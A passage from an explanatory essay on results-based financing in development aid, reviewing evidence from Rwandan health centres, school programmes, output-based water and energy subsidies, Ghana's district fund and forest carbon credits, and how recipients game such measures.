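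| At least four prenatal visits | $0.37 | 18% | +0.8 (−6.3 to 7.9) |
| All infant vaccines, child aged 12 to 23 months | $0.92 | 68% | −5.5 (−18.4 to 7.4) |

Payments for hospital referrals may help explain the large rise in children's visits. A centre earned $0.18 for each visit and another $1.83 if it sent a malnourished child to hospital. Almost half of Rwandan children had stunted growth, so a visit could bring in about $1.10 on average. The hospital had to confirm that it had treated the child and that the referral was appropriate, which made it harder to earn money by referring healthy children.

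Basinga and colleagues think that centres put their effort into the services that paid best and took the least work. A nurse who is already seeing a pregnant woman can give her a tetanus vaccine in a minute. To earn 37 cents for getting her to come four times, the centre would have to find her early in pregnancy and persuade her to return. A full set of infant vaccines also takes many visits, and a national campaign was raising vaccination rates everywhere during the trial.

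The scheme also paid for quality. Every three months a team from the district hospital arrived unannounced and scored each centre from 0 to 1, and the government multiplied the centre's earnings by that score. A centre that earned $1,000 for its services and scored 0.8 received $800. Prenatal care, judged by how closely staff followed the national guidelines, improved by a modest 0.16 standard deviations. The larger number of births therefore did not come at the expense of the prenatal care the researchers measured.

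The trial has two main weaknesses. First, the researchers assigned districts by tossing a coin, but the government then redrew the district boundaries, and some of the new districts contained clinics that already had performance pay. Eight districts had to switch groups as a result. The two groups still looked alike at the start in almost every respect, so this probably had little effect on the results. Second, the scheme rewarded every outcome in the study, directly or through the quality score, so the trial can't show what happened to services the scheme didn't reward.

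Other studies suggest that some of those services may have suffered. In one that Dijkstra cites, researchers interviewed Rwandan health workers, who described an ethical conflict between giving the care a patient needed and giving the care that paid. The interviews also produced several examples of gaming, but no estimate of how common it was. In late 2008, the health ministry interviewed about 1,000 patients and estimated false reporting at under 5%. That is low, but the ministry was checking its own scheme, it did so only once, and the title of its report names just three districts.

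The effects of these schemes depend heavily on the setting. In a randomised trial of a similar scheme in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Huillery and Seban (2017) found that staff worked harder to attract patients and lowered their fees, yet fewer patients came. People may have taken the lower price as a sign of worse care. The centres lost income, staff became less satisfied with their jobs, and newborns' health got worse. An earlier study of performance pay in the country found significant gains in two of the seven outcomes it measured.

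Performance pay can also cost too much for the services it adds. In Afghanistan, clinics with bonuses provided more care for mothers and children than clinics without, though the difference could have been due to chance. Verification took 23% of the programme's costs. According to the doctoral thesis that Dijkstra cites, each year of healthy life gained cost $1,241, well above the estimated limit of $349 for good value in Afghanistan.

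### Schools

A health centre that attends a birth has delivered most of what the donor wants, whereas a child who enrols in school still has to show up, have a competent teacher and learn. A donor can pay for an early step, which the school can control, or for learning, which also depends on the child's home, health and previous schooling.

Dijkstra uses completion rates to illustrate the risk of paying for an intermediate step. Suppose 100 pupils start the final year of primary school and teachers normally hold back 20 of them. A government paid for each pupil who finishes could improve teaching so that more pupils pass. It could also tell teachers to hold nobody back, which would raise the completion rate to 100% without anyone learning more.

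Most donors have still paid for the early steps. A World Bank review of 51 projects that rewarded districts, school managers or NGOs found that only 17% of the indicators measured outcomes such as learning. In Tanzania's national programme, 9% of the possible payments depended on learning. The Girls' Education Challenge was unusual in tying payments to literacy and numeracy tests.

In another World Bank review, Lee and Medina (2019) looked at 41 quantitative studies, most of them from rich countries. Teacher bonuses had mixed effects on learning, with somewhat better results in poorer countries, and there was some evidence of cheating and teaching to the test. On average, grants that rewarded whole schools had no significant effect on learning or dropout. When the grants grew, families sometimes spent less on education, which offset part of the benefit.

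The bonuses worked better when teachers had the resources to respond to them. In Uganda, they improved learning in schools with enough textbooks. In Tanzania, they worked only when the school also received money. Similarly, much of the gain in African clinics came from the money rather than the condition attached to it.

Dijkstra judged that the national programmes in Tanzania, Mozambique and Nepal had limited effects. In Mozambique, payments for a fairer distribution of teachers led to significantly more equal class sizes in the lower primary years. Tanzanian local governments also began to distribute teachers more evenly, until the abolition of school fees left them short of teachers. Some of the other targets were things the governments already planned to do, so donors paid for results they would have got anyway.

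The effect on the data was also mixed. Nepal and Tanzania began to measure learning more regularly because money depended on it. But in all three countries, the agencies that collected the data were sometimes less open or less careful than they should have been, to avoid revealing poor results. Both can happen in one programme, since a ministry may build a better testing system and then hesitate to publish the results.

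### Results that are easy to count

A water connection is an easy milestone to verify. It either exists or doesn't, it stays where the company built it, and the household knows whether water comes out of the tap. A verifier can visit a sample of addresses at any time of year. The milestone is also close to the goal, because a family with a working tap already has most of what the donor wanted to give it.

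The World Bank and other donors have used this method since 2003 under the name output-based aid. The subsidy covers the difference between what a service costs and what a poor household can pay, and the provider usually receives it only after delivery. Suppose a connection costs $300 and the family can afford $100. The company builds it with its own money or a loan, and the donor pays the remaining $200 once an outside verifier confirms that it works. The company bears the cost if the connection fails inspection.

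A review of 12 such water projects found that eight had made at least 95% of the household connections they planned, and five of those beat their target by at least 15%. Another study compared the World Bank's completion reports for 37 output-based projects in water, energy and health with those for 13 traditional ones. About 85% of the output-based projects met their objectives, against 57% of the traditional ones. The traditional group was so small that a different result in one project would change its success rate by almost eight percentage points. Neither study had a proper comparison group, and donors may have chosen the output-based method for projects that were likely to succeed.

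Sweden's aid agency used a similar approach in Zambia from 2017. Its Beyond the Grid Fund paid four companies for each off-grid energy connection they made in rural areas and on the edges of towns. By September 2019 the companies had made 145,000 connections and were on course to reach 306,000 households, institutions and businesses by 2021. Sweden was satisfied enough with the result to extend the scheme to other countries. Dijkstra could find no public account of how the contracts worked.

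A survey of 626 of the companies' customers measured some of what the count leaves out. In it, 83% said their lives had "very much improved". But 36% had run into a problem with the product or service, and 63% of those problems remained unsolved, so more than a fifth of customers probably had a connection that did not work properly. A company that earns its subsidy on the day of installation has little reason to return for repairs, unless the customer is still paying it. Donors could hold back part of the subsidy for a year and pay it only if the connection still worked.

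Auctions can also show whether a subsidy in output-based aid is too high. In 45 projects, companies bid for the contract, usually by naming the smallest subsidy they would accept. In one telecommunications project, the winning company needed no subsidy. Without the auction, a donor might have paid for connections the company would have built anyway and counted them all as results.

A measure needs to be close to the goal as well as easy to count. In 2008 Ghana and four donors set up a fund that gave district governments money they could spend freely. More than two-thirds of it went to districts that met conditions such as publishing their accounts and holding meetings. Independent consultants visited every district to check. Between 2008 and 2013 the share of districts that met the minimum conditions rose from 36% to 96%, and the average performance score rose from 45% to 82%.

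Sabbi and Stroh (2020) later compared the districts' scores with a separate index of local services such as health, water and schooling. Across 216 districts the correlation was 0.11, so variation in one score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the other. Officials in one district held meetings that nobody was interested in and wrote the minutes, while officials in another wrote minutes without holding a meeting.

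The consultants were independent, but they couldn't easily tell from a set of minutes whether anyone had met. Better auditors could have caught the invented meeting, but not the real meetings that served no purpose. Sabbi and Stroh also argue that the donors had as much to gain from rising scores as the districts did, because both could present higher scores as progress. Ghana's fund is therefore an example of checkbox compliance under independent verification.

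### Forest carbon credits

A forest project that sells carbon credits is paid for standing trees that would have disappeared without the project. Satellites can count the standing trees, and preserving them serves the goal of keeping carbon out of the air almost directly. But satellites cannot show how many of those trees would have disappeared, so the seller has to estimate the number from a baseline, a forecast of how much forest the area would have lost without the project.

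A small change in the baseline can greatly change how many credits a project can sell. Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares and loses 400 hectares a year. If the baseline is a loss of 1,000 hectares a year, the project can sell credits for 600. If the true figure is 500, the project has saved only 100, so doubling the baseline has let the seller claim six times the actual savings.

The certification rules left much of this estimate to the developer. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four methods that early projects used. In each, experts picked a "reference" area and used its past deforestation to predict deforestation in the project area. Two of the methods, which covered 30 of the 44 projects in the study, allowed either a historical average or a line fitted to past rates. If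 a reference area lost 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 1.1% of its forest in four successive years, the average is 0.75%, while a straight line predicts 1.25% for the next year. A project that then loses 0.6% can claim to have saved 0.15% of its forest using the average, or 0.65% using the line.

Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations that compared, after the fact, each project with similar unprotected land. Thirty-six of the 44 projects had reduced deforestation, though the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The average ratio per project was only 4.1, so the projects with the biggest claims probably exaggerated the most. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru had claimed too little.

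The reference areas explain part of the gap. One Peruvian project used land just outside its border as its reference area. That land took an average of 13.8 hours to reach, against 25.5 hours for the project, so loggers and farmers would get to it first, and it had already lost more of its forest. Among the 17 projects that published maps, the reference areas were generally easier to reach and less forested than the projects. They lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% in the areas that researchers had matched to the projects, though with so few projects this difference was not statistically significant. Swinfield and colleagues attribute the rest of the over-crediting to unrealistic forecasts.

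Two other recent estimates are somewhat less severe. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) evaluated 52 projects in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*. iDiv, the German research centre where one of them works, reports that about 35 million of up to 228 million credits issued by the end of 2022, or 15%, probably represented real reductions. It also gives a figure of 13.2% for tradable credits. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) puts the share at 25% for avoided deforestation. The three estimates, which range from about 9% to 25%, cover different projects and are not fully independent of each other, but all imply that most of the credits did not represent real reductions.

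Swinfield and colleagues report that some people in the carbon industry reject these findings. These critics argue that the evaluations use different methods and disagree with one another. They also say researchers rely on global satellite maps, which miss deforestation that the projects' own, more detailed maps would show. If the global maps missed trees lost outside a project, the project would seem to have saved less forest than it did.

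Swinfield and colleagues tested the second objection inside 36 projects. The global map showed more deforestation than the projects had reported, a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. When they changed the definition of forest to include degraded areas, the two sources no longer differed significantly. This only partly answers the objection, because the projects had not reported deforestation in their reference areas, so nobody could make the same comparison there. On the first objection, the evaluations do vary, but they consistently show that over-crediting was widespread. Researchers who had produced at least four of the six evaluations also co-wrote the synthesis, so it is more a summary of their own field's work than an outside audit.

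The sellers' better defence is the finding that most projects did some good. Julia Jones, a co-author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". A donor who gave money to protect a forest might be content with a project that saved a quarter of what it promised. An airline that bought the credits to cancel out its emissions would have a more serious problem, because only one of every four tonnes it emitted had been offset.

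Auditors had approved these credits. Probst and colleagues explain that a third party accepted by the crediting programme checks each project before the programme issues credits. But an auditor who confirms that a developer followed the rules will approve an inflated baseline if the rules allow it. The buyer may not object either, because a company that wants to call itself carbon neutral can do so with a weak credit as easily as with a strong one, and the weak one is probably cheaper. The donors in Ghana had a similar interest in good scores. Doubts about the credits eventually contributed to a fall of more than $1.1 billion in the value of the voluntary carbon market in 2023. Buyers who could not tell good credits from bad ones presumably stopped buying from honest projects as well.

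Probst and colleagues also looked beyond forests, combining 14 studies of 2,346 projects that had received about a fifth of all the credits ever issued. They estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real emission reductions. The share was highest for the HFC-23 plants discussed earlier, at 68%, and only 11% for efficient cooking stoves. Wind farms showed no significant reductions, even though meters record their output exactly, because selling credits doesn't reduce emissions any further if investors would have built the wind farm anyway.

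### Where the parties want different things

The table compares the main schemes in this section.

| Scheme | Steps from paid action to goal | Ease of measurement | Who verified | Result | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwandan health centres | Some | Easy for visits, harder for quality | District committees and hospitals; outside survey firms for the trial | More births in facilities and more child visits; no change in vaccination | Under 5% false reports in one check; examples in interviews |
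| School programmes in Tanzania, Mozambique and Nepal | Many | Easy for enrolment, hard for learning | Mainly national agencies | Limited | Some agencies avoided revealing poor results |
| Output-based water projects | Few | Easy | Outside verifiers | 8 of 12 made at least 95% of planned connections | Not examined |
| Off-grid energy in Zambia | Few | Easy for connections, harder for lasting service | Not public | 145,000 connections by September 2019 | Not examined |
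| Ghana's district fund | Many | Easy | Independent consultants | Scores rose from 45% to 82%, with almost no relation to services | Found |
| Forest carbon credits | Few | Easy for trees, impossible for the baseline | Auditors accepted by the crediting programme | 36 of 44 projects slowed deforestation; claims were 10.7 times too high | Biased baselines found; intent unclear |

Dijkstra concludes that results-based financing is most useful when the two parties start with different aims. An energy company has no commercial reason to serve a village that can't pay the full price, and a subsidy for each connection gives it one. A health ministry that already wants to reduce maternal deaths mostly lacks money. She would give such a ministry general funding, perhaps with technical help and minimum standards, and save the cost of defining and checking results.

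But, as she acknowledges, a party with different aims also has more reason to game the measure. The earlier model of the clinic shows why. Suppose the clinic now values each real result at *a* for its own sake, in addition to the payment *b*. It then produces *a* + *b* real results, while the number of false ones still depends only on *b*. The donor wants one unit of real results, there are no checks, and *k*, the difficulty of falsification, is 2 as before.

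| How much the clinic values a real result (*a*) | Payment needed (*b*) | Real results | False results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A donor most needs to pay per result when the clinic's reports are least reliable. A clinic that fully shares the donor's aim needs no such payment and has no reason to lie. One that doesn't care about the aim at all will do the same work if paid per result, but a third of its report will be false.

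A donor may not know which kind of recipient it has. Every ministry that wants a grant will say it shares the donor's aims, and in some cases the minister will share them but the nurses won't. The Central American governments in the Salud Mesoamérica Initiative probably wanted healthier mothers in poor districts, but they had little information about those districts until someone collected data there. Past behaviour is a better guide than stated aims. If a government has paid for vaccines out of its own budget for ten years, it probably doesn't need a bonus to continue.

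Where aims differ, the donor can look for results that are hard to fake. A water connection is much harder to fake than a line in a register, because the company would have to produce a pipe, a tap and a family willing to say that they use it. If falsification were ten times as hard as in the table, with *k* at 20, even the indifferent recipient would add only 0.05 false units to each real one, so less than 5% of its report would be false before any audit.
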